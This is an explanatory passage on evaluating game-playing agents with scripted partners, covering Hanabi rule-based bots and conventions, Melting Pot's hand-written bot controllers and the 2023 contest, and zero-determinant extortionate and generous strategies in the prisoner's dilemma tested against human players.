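The OvercookedV2 critique changes how evaluators should read failures with scripted cooks. Gessler and colleagues noticed that trained agents stop making progress when a human leaves plates on several counters, as the Dish Everywhere script does. A low score with that script may mean that the agent can't handle a cluttered kitchen, whoever cluttered it. Failure with Tomato Placement could also come from an unfamiliar kitchen, because an agent that has only seen onions in pots has never had to decide what to do with a pot of tomatoes.

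An evaluator can use Knott and colleagues' groups of tests to separate the two explanations by starting the agent in the awkward position with several different partners. If the agent fails with all of them, it has not learned to handle the position. If it handles the tomato pot when its partner cooks onions but goes back to adding onions when its partner keeps using tomatoes, it has trouble adapting to its partner. Gessler and colleagues' method of saving positions during play could supply the starting positions.

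Scripts suit this kind of test because the evaluator can change one habit at a time. The evaluator can check whether an agent finishes a soup that someone else started, uses an onion left on the counter, lets a partner past, or takes over from one who has stopped playing. A scripted cook that plans its own routes can also work in a new kitchen without retraining or human recordings, which the cloned players could not do in the kitchens with tomatoes.

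## Rule-based players in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, a player's moves are also messages, and two players who interpret them differently can lose even though they share the same score. A Hanabi script therefore contains both a way of playing and a convention about what particular moves signal. This differs from a cooking game, where an onion that a scripted cook puts in a pot is there whatever the other cook believes.

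Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for each card, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

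- *Give a hint.* The player points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- *Discard a card.* The team gets a token back, and the player draws a new card.
- *Play a card.* If it is the next card in its stack, it scores. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or after each player takes one last turn once the deck runs out.

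### Why players need conventions

Players must know a card's colour and number to be certain what it is, but the team does not have enough hints to identify every card it needs. Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 regained by discarding, and four for completed stacks.

Players can learn more from a hint than it literally states by considering why a teammate chose it. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the red 1 is the only 1 played so far, and a teammate holds another red 1 and a blue 1. The hint "1" would point out both cards, though the red one is useless, while "blue" points out only the card the team needs. A teammate who assumes that hints mark playable cards will play the blue card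 without knowing its number, whereas one who takes the hint literally learns only that the card is blue.

Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, in which one player hints at a card that cannot be played yet. The next player sees that the hint would lead to a mistake, concludes that they must be holding the missing card, and plays it first. The team plays two cards for one hint token, but only if both teammates reason the same way.

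Conventions can also be arbitrary, in that different ones can work as long as the team shares them. Bard and colleagues trained several agents separately with the same learning method. One used colour hints to signal that the teammate could discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to signal which card to play.

### A player written as a list of rules

A rule-based Hanabi player is usually an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. On its turn, the program takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. Walton-Rivers and colleagues' player IGGI has five rules. Suppose that in a two-player game the red stack has reached 2, the blue, green and yellow stacks have reached 1, and the white stack is empty. IGGI has five cards and has been told only that its second-oldest card is a 1. Its partner holds a blue 2 and has been told nothing about it.

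1. *Play a card if its identity is certain and it is playable.* IGGI does not know both the colour and the number of any card, so it moves on.
2. *Play a card that is guaranteed to be playable.* The 1 is playable only if it is white, so IGGI moves on.
3. *Tell a teammate the colour or number of a useful card.* The blue 2 is playable, so IGGI gives a hint about it and its turn ends.
4. *Discard a card that cannot be played.* IGGI reaches this rule only if the team has no tokens. The 1 might still be white, so IGGI keeps it.
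5. *Discard the oldest card.* IGGI does this if nothing else applies.

If someone had already played the white 1, rule 4 would discard IGGI's 1 before rule 5 could throw away the oldest card.

The description of rule 4 has a gap like the one in Gradual, the prisoner's dilemma strategy with two versions. The rule covers a card that "cannot be played at the end of the turn". Read literally, that includes a 5 that a partner has just pointed out to save it, even though each colour has only one 5. Walton-Rivers and colleagues' examples are all cards that can never be played, which suggests they meant a narrower rule.

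Small changes to a player's rule list matter to its partner. IGGI and Cautious differ only in the last step, where Cautious discards a random card and IGGI discards its oldest, so a partner can predict which of IGGI's cards is at risk. Piers takes chances when the team has more than one life left, playing a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable. Walton-Rivers and colleagues deliberately made Flawed weak. It plays a card that is at least 25% likely to be playable and gives random hints, so a good partner has to keep it informed about its own cards.

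IGGI's rules do not account for why a partner gave a hint. If its partner in the example is another IGGI, the partner will not play the blue 2 after one hint, because neither "blue" nor "2" guarantees that the card is playable. If a person gives IGGI a single hint and expects it to play the card, IGGI will not do so, and may later discard the card as its oldest.

### Human-like conventions and hat codes

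Stronger scripts assume more about their partners. SmartBot tracks what all players know about each player's cards. When it can work out from its own view that one of its cards is safe to play, it plays the card, so its partner doesn't need to use a hint on it. FireFlower uses conventions modelled on human play, such as treating most hints as a signal to play a card, usually the newest one. It considers each possible move and its partner's likely reply before choosing.

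HatBot uses a code based on puzzles in which people deduce the colour of their own hats. It plays the five-player game, where everyone holds four cards. The player giving a hint works out the best instruction for each of the four teammates. An instruction is to play or discard one of the teammate's four cards, so there are eight possible instructions, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because the player can choose any of four teammates and hint at either colour or number.

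Suppose the instructions for the four teammates are 3, 0, 5 and 6. Their sum is 14, which has a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives the hint that stands for 6. The first teammate can see the other three hands and works out that their instructions are 0, 5 and 6, which add up to 11. The only number from 0 to 7 that brings 11 to a total with remainder 6 is 3, so the first teammate follows instruction 3. The other teammates do the same calculation for themselves, so the player instructs all four with a single hint token. The hint's literal meaning is irrelevant to the code, and a partner who doesn't know the code will draw the wrong conclusions from it.

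The table gives Bard and colleagues' average scores for teams of copies of one player. WTFWThat uses a related code that conveys card information instead of instructions. Rainbow and ACHA are learned agents, trained for 100 million and 20 billion turns respectively.

| Player | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Rules | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
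| FireFlower | Rules | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | Rules, hat code | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | Rules, hat code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learned | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learned | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |

WTFWThat achieved a perfect score in 91.5% of five-player games. With two players, it has the lowest average score in the table, probably because each coded hint reaches only one player. A third learned agent, BAD, scored 23.92 with two players, more than any of the scripts. With three or more players, every script beat the other two learned agents.

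### Partners with other conventions

Bard and colleagues paired ten separately trained ACHA agents with each other and with a Rainbow agent in two-player games. Each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except a copy of themselves.

The scripts' results do not show how well they play with unfamiliar partners. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with ACHA, SmartBot crashed every time because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treat as impossible. After simple fixes, the pair scored zero. The researchers assumed that other combinations with scripts would do equally badly and did not test them. An evaluator who recorded such a crash as a zero would blame the tested agent for a fault in the scripted partner.

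Part of the collapse also comes from the scoring. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give zero points to a team that loses all its lives, while much other research counts the cards the team had already played. A team that plays 17 cards and then loses its last life scores 0 under the first system and 17 under the second. Bard and colleagues found that the choice of system made a considerable difference with unfamiliar partners, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

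*The Hanabi Challenge* proposed a standard test for future research. The tested agent watches ten games that its new partner played with copies of itself, so that it can learn the partner's convention before playing one game with that partner. The evaluator repeats this at least 1,000 times. As of 2020, nobody had published an agent that used the sample games, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020).

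### Fixed pools and competitions

Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested a search program that plays out possible continuations of the game. They scored each agent by its average result across a fixed pool of rule-based partners. The plain version of the program did poorly, but a version with a model of how its partner would move did significantly better. They left hat-guessing players out of the pool because such a model would need to know the searching player's own cards, which the rules hide from that player.

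*The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describes a contest with two tracks. In the first, entries played with copies of themselves. In the second, they played with a pool of other players whose exact members the organisers kept secret beforehand. James Goodman's entry won both tracks, scoring 20.57 with copies of itself and 13.28 with the pool. It combined search with a running estimate of which known strategy its partner resembled most.

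Canaan and colleagues came second with a fixed rule list that an evolutionary search had assembled, partly by testing lists with the 2017 pool. It scored 17.52 with copies of itself, about three points behind Goodman's entry, and 12.85 with the pool, only 0.43 behind, so adapting to a partner added little to the score with the pool. Bard and colleagues also question how well Goodman's entry would do with partners not built from published rules.

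Canaan and colleagues propose publishing a method that generates partners, as a middle way between public and secret pools. They measured how often a player gives a hint when it can, and how much it knows on average about the cards it plays. They divided each scale into steps of 0.05 and searched for the best rule list for each combination of steps. They also built an agent that estimates its partner's place on these scales and switches to a suitable strategy. It beat a single general strategy when the estimate was right, but the estimate was often wrong, apparently because the agent's own play changed how its partner behaved.

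The choice of scripted partners also matters in training. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow agents with rule-based partners. Most learned to play well only with partners they had trained with, but training with one particular partner led to a much more general strategy.

### Leaving the partner out of the set

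The Hanabi Open Agent Dataset provides ready-made bots, including versions of IGGI and Piers. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) combined four of the dataset's bots with a Rainbow agent and two agents trained with another learning method, MAPPO. The table shows average scores over 1,000 two-player games between some of these agents.

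| Player | With a copy | With IGGI | With Piers | With Holmesbot | With Valuebot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 16.97 | – | 12.75 | 2.06 | 4.21 |
| Piers | 17.17 | 13.24 | – | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Holmesbot | 15.76 | 1.96 | 0.32 | – | 17.44 |
| Valuebot | 18.50 | 3.58 | 0.99 | 17.49 | – |
| Rainbow | 22.01 | 4.56 | 8.58 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| MAPPO-1 | 23.99 | 3.91 | 8.87 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The four bots form two families, IGGI with Piers and Holmesbot with Valuebot. Bots from the same family play well together, but a pair from different families scores between 0.3 and 4.2. Scripted players can therefore fail with each other as badly as learned ones do.

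Zand and colleagues' method, OSA, starts with a set of known strategies. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates the partner's strategy and the cards in OSA's own hand, and rules out strategies that would almost never make that move. It then plays the most likely remaining strategy so that the two players match. The probing program in the prisoner's dilemma also identified its partner's strategy, but did so to exploit the partner.

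Zand and colleagues tested OSA with the partner's strategy in the set and then with it removed. The last column gives the best score among the remaining six strategies, which an evaluator could know only by testing all six.

| Partner | Strategy in the set | Strategy left out | Drop | Best remaining strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-1 | 22.96 | 10.44 | 12.52 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO-2 | 21.74 | 11.90 | 9.84 | 15.66 |
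| Rainbow | 19.98 | 11.36 | 8.62 | 16.30 |
| Piers | 16.35 | 9.92 | 6.43 | 12.75 |
| IGGI | 16.09 | 10.03 | 6.06 | 13.24 |
| Valuebot | 16.10 | 14.28 | 1.82 | 17.44 |
| Holmesbot | 13.79 | 13.31 | 0.48 | 17.49 |

OSA still adapts somewhat when the partner's strategy is missing. With Piers as the partner, OSA averages 9.92 points, while picking one of the other six strategies at random would average 6.59. But the two smallest drops are for Holmesbot and Valuebot, and each still had a close relative in the set. An evaluator who held out only Holmesbot would conclude that OSA handles new partners almost perfectly. Holding out whole families of strategies, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, would be a harder test.

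### Which teammates people prefer

People's opinions of their teammates do not follow these scores closely. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, a learned agent. Other-Play's training discourages arbitrary conventions, and the agent had the best published score with unfamiliar partners. Most participants rated themselves as experienced, and none knew which agent they were playing with.

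The researchers had expected the learned agent, Other-Play, to score higher and be more popular than the rule-based SmartBot. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), though 29 participants were too few to rule out a modest one. Participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork, and generally disliked playing with Other-Play.

A larger study by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured a range of agents without human players and then had 241 people play with them. This time some learned agents were among the most popular and ranked above the rule-based ones. They were trained with off-belief learning, which keeps an agent from relying on a private code when it interprets its partner's earlier moves. The 2021 result therefore seems to reflect a dislike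 of one learned agent more than a general preference for rule-based ones.

The 2025 study also found that the score a person and an agent achieved together predicted the person's preferences less well than three other measures: the diversity of the agent's actions, a game-theoretic measure of strategic dominance, and how well the agent played with other AI agents. Evaluators can measure the last of these without recruiting anyone, but they need a varied set of agents. SmartBot, for example, averaged 23.3 with copies of itself and 10.4 with other agents.

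*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* reports that the best average score for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15 in 2021, compared with 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. Siu and colleagues' 2021 survey of published results lists 15.8 for Other-Play, from a much smaller group of people. These averages come from different players and conditions. Bard and colleagues observed that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the human figures. Newer studies have concentrated on what people think of their teammates. Attig and colleagues, for example, tested their questionnaires with Piers as the rule-based agent.

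### Knowing a convention and being able to cooperate

MAPPO-1 averages 24 points with a copy of itself and zero with Holmesbot. The players share a score, so unwillingness to cooperate can't explain the zero. Inability to cooperate is also a poor explanation, since MAPPO-1 averages about 15 with MAPPO-2. An evaluator who used only Holmesbot as a partner would rate Valuebot an excellent teammate and MAPPO-1 a hopeless one, even though the main difference is that Valuebot's rules happen to fit Holmesbot's.

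Scripts in other games can also rely on conventions. The Southampton entries in the prisoner's dilemma competition cooperated only with players that knew their opening sequence. Tit for tat requires much less shared knowledge, because it cooperates with any partner that cooperates. In Hanabi, a partner like IGGI, which takes hints literally, comes closest to requiring so little shared knowledge, although a tested agent still has to learn that one hint is rarely enough to get it to play a card.

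Evaluators can check for this confound by publishing the scores of every pair of bots in the roster, as Bard and colleagues recommend. Bots that share a convention, such as IGGI and Piers, then show up as blocks of high scores.

Evaluators can let the tested agent play several games with the same partner. Its score in the first game depends heavily on whether it already knows a compatible convention, while later improvement shows that it can learn one. When Zand and colleagues gave OSA up to four games to settle on a strategy, its average score with the left-out Holmesbot rose from 13.31 to 17.33, close to the best any strategy in its set could achieve. With Piers, it rose only from 9.92 to 11.43. OSA can choose only among the strategies it already has, so even its improvement depends partly on which conventions its designers supplied.

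## Hand-written controllers for Melting Pot's background bots

Some of the bots in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, combine hand-written rules that decide what the bot should do with a trained neural network that controls its movement. A Hanabi script only has to choose a hint, a discard or a card to play, but a script for a game where players walk around a map also has to handle movement. The scripted cooks in Overcooked used route-planning rules for this.

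The code page for Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* lists over 50 games and over 256 test scenarios. Each scenario mixes the agents under test with background bots they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lets researchers train their agents on the games as much as they like, but not with the bots. The tested agents outnumber the bots in some scenarios, and the bots outnumber them in others. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents only.

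The designers trained most of the bots with ordinary reinforcement learning but altered the rewards. For example, a penalty for firing a weapon produces a pacifist. Some of the other bots have hand-written controllers.

### Written goals and learned movement

Some behaviour is hard to describe with a single reward. A reward for cleaning a river produces a bot that always cleans, not one that cleans only when others do. Agapiou and colleagues build this second kind of bot from two parts, an approach they call Puppet:

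- *The network* receives an image of the game and a goal, such as cleaning or eating. During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns a reward for following the current one.
- *The controller* is a short piece of Python code that chooses the goal. Its rules have the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour."

The same game event, such as removing pollution from the river, can give the network its reward in training and also trigger a rule in the controller.

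*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is easier than training a tested agent because the events carry information about the other players. A tested agent doesn't get that information and has to learn from images and its final reward.

Scripting the movement as well would have meant writing separate rules in each game for everything the network learns. Two teams in a later contest did this for four of the games. One identified each object from the colour of particular pixels. The other searched for the shortest path to its target and treated every square an opponent could shoot at as an obstacle.

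### A conditional cleaner, step by step

In Clean Up, seven players each earn a point for every apple they eat in an orchard. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Players can remove pollution only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to clean, and each would rather someone else did it.

In one scenario, six tested agents meet a bot that starts out cooperative:

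1. The controller sets the goal to cleaning. The network takes the bot to the river, where it cleans for at least 200 steps whatever the others do.
2. The controller then checks how many other players are cleaning. If there are at least two, it keeps the goal.
3. If there are fewer than two, it changes the goal to eating, and the network takes the bot to the orchard.
4. If two others clean later, the controller changes the goal back.

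A tested agent sees only nine rows of squares ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, so from the orchard it may not see the river at all. Its only clues may be that a new player has arrived among the trees and that the apples are growing back more slowly. An agent that would have returned the bot's cooperation can therefore fail this test because it never noticed the bot's rule.

Agapiou and colleagues made several versions of this bot by changing a few settings:

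| Bots in the scenario | Tested agents | Other cleaners needed | Starts by cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "nice" reciprocator | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| One reciprocator | 6 | 2 | No |
| One suspicious reciprocator | 6 | 3 | No |
| Two suspicious reciprocators | 5 | 3 | No |
| Five suspicious reciprocators | 2 | 3 | No |

With two suspicious bots, three tested agents have to clean before the bots join in. After that, each bot counts the other as a cleaner, so two tested agents are enough to keep both bots cleaning.

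The last row contains a mistake. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the visitors need to clean only once, with at least three individuals, after which the five bots keep each other cleaning. But there are only two visitors, so if the bots wait for three cleaners, the visitors can never start them. Either the threshold or the number of visitors must differ from the description.

### What counts as a defection

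Even a strategy as simple as tit for tat needs extra rules when it is played on a map. In Melting Pot's spatial prisoner's dilemma, players pick up green tokens to cooperate and red tokens to defect, and a round ends when one player fires a beam at the other. Each player starts a round with one token of each colour, and the payoff depends on the mixture. A player who picks up five green tokens therefore has six green and one red, which counts as six-sevenths cooperation. Two such players earn 2.84 points each, instead of the 3 they would earn for full cooperation. If one of them picks up five red tokens instead, that player earns 4.16 and the other 0.59.

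A tit-for-tat controller needs a cut-off for how much red counts as a defection, and two programmers could choose different ones. The tested agent cannot see its partner's tokens, so it has to watch what the partner picks up or work out the partner's choice from its own payoff.

One of the bots defects until the tested agent punishes it by defecting, and then plays tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates never triggers the change, and an agent that always defects triggers it but gains nothing from it. An agent that plays tit for tat also does badly. If the bot's first tit-for-tat move copies the agent's punishment, the two defect forever. If the bot opens with cooperation, they take turns defecting. The agent has to forgive the bot to reach steady cooperation, and how much it loses by not forgiving depends on the bot's first tit-for-tat move.

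The two-player game Coins has similar bots with exact time limits. Players earn 1 point for any coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. A "generous" bot takes only its own colour until the tested agent has taken three coins of the bot's colour within 150 steps. It then takes coins of either colour for 150 steps. The tested agent can therefore take two of the bot's coins in any 150 steps without punishment, which implies that it can earn more than by taking only its own colour, contrary to what Agapiou and colleagues write. The "harsh" version retaliates after a single coin, so the agent can't do this.

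Agapiou and colleagues found that none of the agents they trained learned to cooperate in Coins, although the agents' scores looked good. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, and an agent that moves at random does so badly in Coins that every other agent scores near 1.

### The 2023 contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference, tested how entries performed alongside these bots. It used four games, which were an eight-player version of the spatial prisoner's dilemma, a game about planting berries, a game about claiming territory, and Clean Up. The organisers built the bots by the same methods as before, including hand-written controllers. They rescaled scores using earlier baseline agents, so a score above 1 meant that an entry beat the best baseline.

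| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out | 23 | 8 |

The share of teams above the baseline rose from 11% to 35%, but only because 50 fewer teams took part in the later phases. Trivedi and colleagues chart the final scores of the top 12 teams but don't show each team's public score alongside its held-out score. The contest results therefore don't show how much individual entries' scores fell against new bots, whereas the rock-paper-scissors experiments did.

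The final test was also partly familiar to the teams. Its 51 scenarios included the 12 practice ones, and teams had been adjusting their entries to their practice scores for ten days. The organisers later concluded that the final scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

The first-place entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, had no learned parts. The team wrote a separate set of rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed. Another of the five entries that Trivedi and colleagues describe in detail, from the team monkey_king, was also purely rule-based.

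In the prisoner's dilemma, agents from the winning entry, Marlshmallows, prefer red tokens and look for a partner after picking up two, which amounts to three-quarters defection. Half of the public scenarios for this game were visits to bots that retaliate for the rest of the game after one, two or three defections. Marlshmallows had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed, but it came first overall because the ranking averaged the scores from all four games.

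### Telling teammates from bots

Several of the best entries tried to identify the bots. In the territory game, players paint walls to claim them and can shoot each other out of the game. Each Marlshmallows agent begins by turning and painting in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a bot. When two of the agents first meet later on, each must fire its paint beam once as a signal. There are only eight other players, so anyone who fires more than eight times must be a bot. From step 70, the agents break through walls to take territory that is unclaimed or belongs to bots.

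In Clean Up, the agents walk to the western wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only eat. The cleaners can stop cleaning when they see enough other players in the water, the reverse of the reciprocating bot's rule. The monkey_king agents also line up, by step 30, and divide the jobs according to how many teammates they count.

A third team, called rookie, planned to paint its agents an unpopular colour in the berry game so that they could recognise each other. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and found out only on the last day, so its agents did poorly in that game.

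The Southampton team used the same kind of signal in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma competition. Melting Pot averages the score over all the tested agents, so every team has a reason to develop such a signal. Teams could also use it to exploit the bots' rules. Trivedi and colleagues describe a Clean Up scenario in which the bots clean once a single tested agent starts. The agents lined up to identify each other, got a bot to start cleaning, and then all went to eat apples. They were free riding on a bot whose conditional rule is supposed to make free riding unprofitable.

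The contest defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the ranking counted only the tested agents' rewards. An agent can increase its own reward while reducing social welfare. In Coins, which was not part of the contest, taking the other player's coin raises the agent's own score by 1 and lowers the total by 1. In the contest, entries with high scores often left the bots with low rewards, and this was worst among the hard-coded entries. One video from the territory game shows two agents removing the only bot and then sharing the territory peacefully.

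Trivedi and colleagues say they had assumed that learned entries would not exploit the difference between teammates and bots, and had not accounted for hand-written entries. They recommend ranking entries separately in each game and using several measures of social welfare. The bots' average reward, which Agapiou and colleagues had already proposed as a secondary measure, would have exposed the problem. The successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents and again kept its final scenarios hidden, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

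### Reading half of a bot

Like a script, the controller lets evaluators read the bot's intention and change one number while keeping everything else the same. If an agent does well with the bot that needs two other cleaners and badly with the one that needs three, the likely cause is the threshold, provided both bots use the same network. Changing the threshold of a fully learned bot would require retraining, which could also change how the bot moves.

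The network is much harder to inspect than the controller. It contains several ways of acting and learns how to combine them for each goal, so no particular part of it does the cleaning. It can also fail while the controller works correctly. If the controller chooses cleaning but the bot gets stuck behind other players, the bot looks like a free rider to the tested agent, which may reasonably stop cooperating. An evaluator relying on the controller's code would then wrongly blame the agent.

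The designers check for such failures by running each bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and rejecting any that don't do what they were trained to do. Among these other bots, they try to include some that behave as tested agents are likely to. But agents that line up against a wall or signal with paint may be unlike anything the network met in training. Evaluators could record the controller's goal at every step and report how often the network achieved it with each tested agent. A drop in that figure would suggest a fault in the bot.

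Sharing the bots works better than describing them because anyone who installs Melting Pot can run the same scenarios. This avoids the confusion over the two Overcooked scripts that both put onions on a counter. But a researcher who wanted the conditional cleaner in a different game, or in a version of Clean Up with new graphics, could copy only the rule. They would have to retrain the network, and even with the same rule, the new bot might not reach the river as quickly, clean as well or get in the way as often as the old one.

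## Programmed partners that extort or give

Melting Pot's conditional cleaner uses thresholds that its designers chose by judgment, and how much an agent gains by cooperating with it cannot be read from its code. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a designer can calculate this gain in advance. Some scripts make steady cooperation the tested agent's most profitable reply and fix how the two players divide the gains. An extortionate script takes the larger share, while a generous script bears most of the loss when cooperation fails.

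### Four probabilities that fix a relation between scores

These scripts are memory-one strategies. The four numbers given for each one below are its probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after cooperating alone, after defecting alone and after mutual defection, in that order. Tit for tat's are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some choices of the four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, force a linear relation between the players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They call these zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets a determinant to zero.

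Their worked example uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 3, so the extortioner's average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the tested agent's does. The probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, as derived in the table. The "imbalance" is (extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (agent's points − 1), which is zero when the scores fit the factor exactly.

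| Previous round | Extortioner's points | Agent's points | Imbalance | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Each chance of cooperating equals the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, plus 1/26 of the imbalance. The chance always stays between 0 and 1, so its rises and falls must cancel out over a long match. The average imbalance is therefore zero, as the designer wanted, however the agent picks its moves. Press and Dyson also prove that an agent gains no advantage from remembering more of the match than the script does.

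Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. It earns 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or 3.73 points a round, and its partner earns 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner therefore earns 2.73 points more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, three times its partner's 0.91. An agent that always defects soon reaches mutual defection, which the extortioner never leaves because its fourth probability is 0, so the agent earns about 1. The agent's best response is to cooperate in every round, although the extortioner gains three times as much from it.

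Tit for tat does badly against an extortioner. Its score always stays close to its opponent's, and with an extortion factor of 3, the two scores can be equal only if both are 1. Two extortioners also score 1 each when they meet, so extortion can do poorly in a population even though it never loses a match.

A generous script uses the same construction with 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, as the reference point. One such script has the probabilities 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11, and its average payoff is three times as far below 3 as the agent's. If the agent always cooperates, both earn 3. If the agent always defects, it earns 2.23 and the script earns 0.69. An agent that switches from always defecting to always cooperating therefore gains 0.77 points a round with this script and 0.91 with the extortionate one.

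Press and Dyson expected a player who simply adjusts towards higher scores to give in to an extortioner. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every such player ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round against the extortioner's 3.94, though they had no general proof. A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to give in. Press and Dyson compare that situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

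### People against the programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested the theory on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, or ten cents for each point in the usual payoffs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

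The strong programs used a factor of 3 and the mild ones a factor of 1.5. The strong extortioner's cooperation probabilities are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. It enforces the same relation as Press and Dyson's example but reacts twice as sharply, which keeps the scores closer to the predicted relation in a short match. The extortioners defected in the first round, and the generous programs cooperated.

| Program | Students | Program's cents per round | Student's cents per round | Student's cooperation rate |
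|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 30% |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 40% |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 65% |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 28.0 | 70% |

The extortioners outscored the students they played, as the theory guarantees, but the generous programs earned more than the extortioners did. With a fully cooperative partner, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round instead of 19. Including a €10 show-up fee, students averaged €17.65 against the strong extortioner and €26.78 against the strongly generous program.

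Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which was not a statistically significant change. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. Each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation rate with the strong extortioner was associated with a loss of 1.1 cents a round for the student and 2.9 cents for the program.

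Hilbe and colleagues see this as costly punishment of unfairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity could also account for much of the gap. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. The extortioners cooperated in 23% of rounds and the generous programs in 74%. At those rates, a student would cooperate 35% of the time with the extortioners and 66% with the generous programs, close to the observed 34% and 68%. The programs' moves partly depended on the students', so this doesn't prove what caused the difference, but the students could have behaved this way without noticing any extortion.

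Reciprocity also keeps people in mutual defection. After both players defect, the extortioner always defects again, so a student who tries to restart cooperation earns nothing in the next round. In the round after that, the strong extortioner cooperates with a probability of only 54%. Someone who gives up after one or two attempts never learns that persisting raises earnings.

### Longer matches with a known program

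Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, asked whether the earlier students had lacked time to learn or had behaved differently because they might be playing a person. They paired 256 students with the two strong programs in matches of 60 or 500 rounds. Half the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program.

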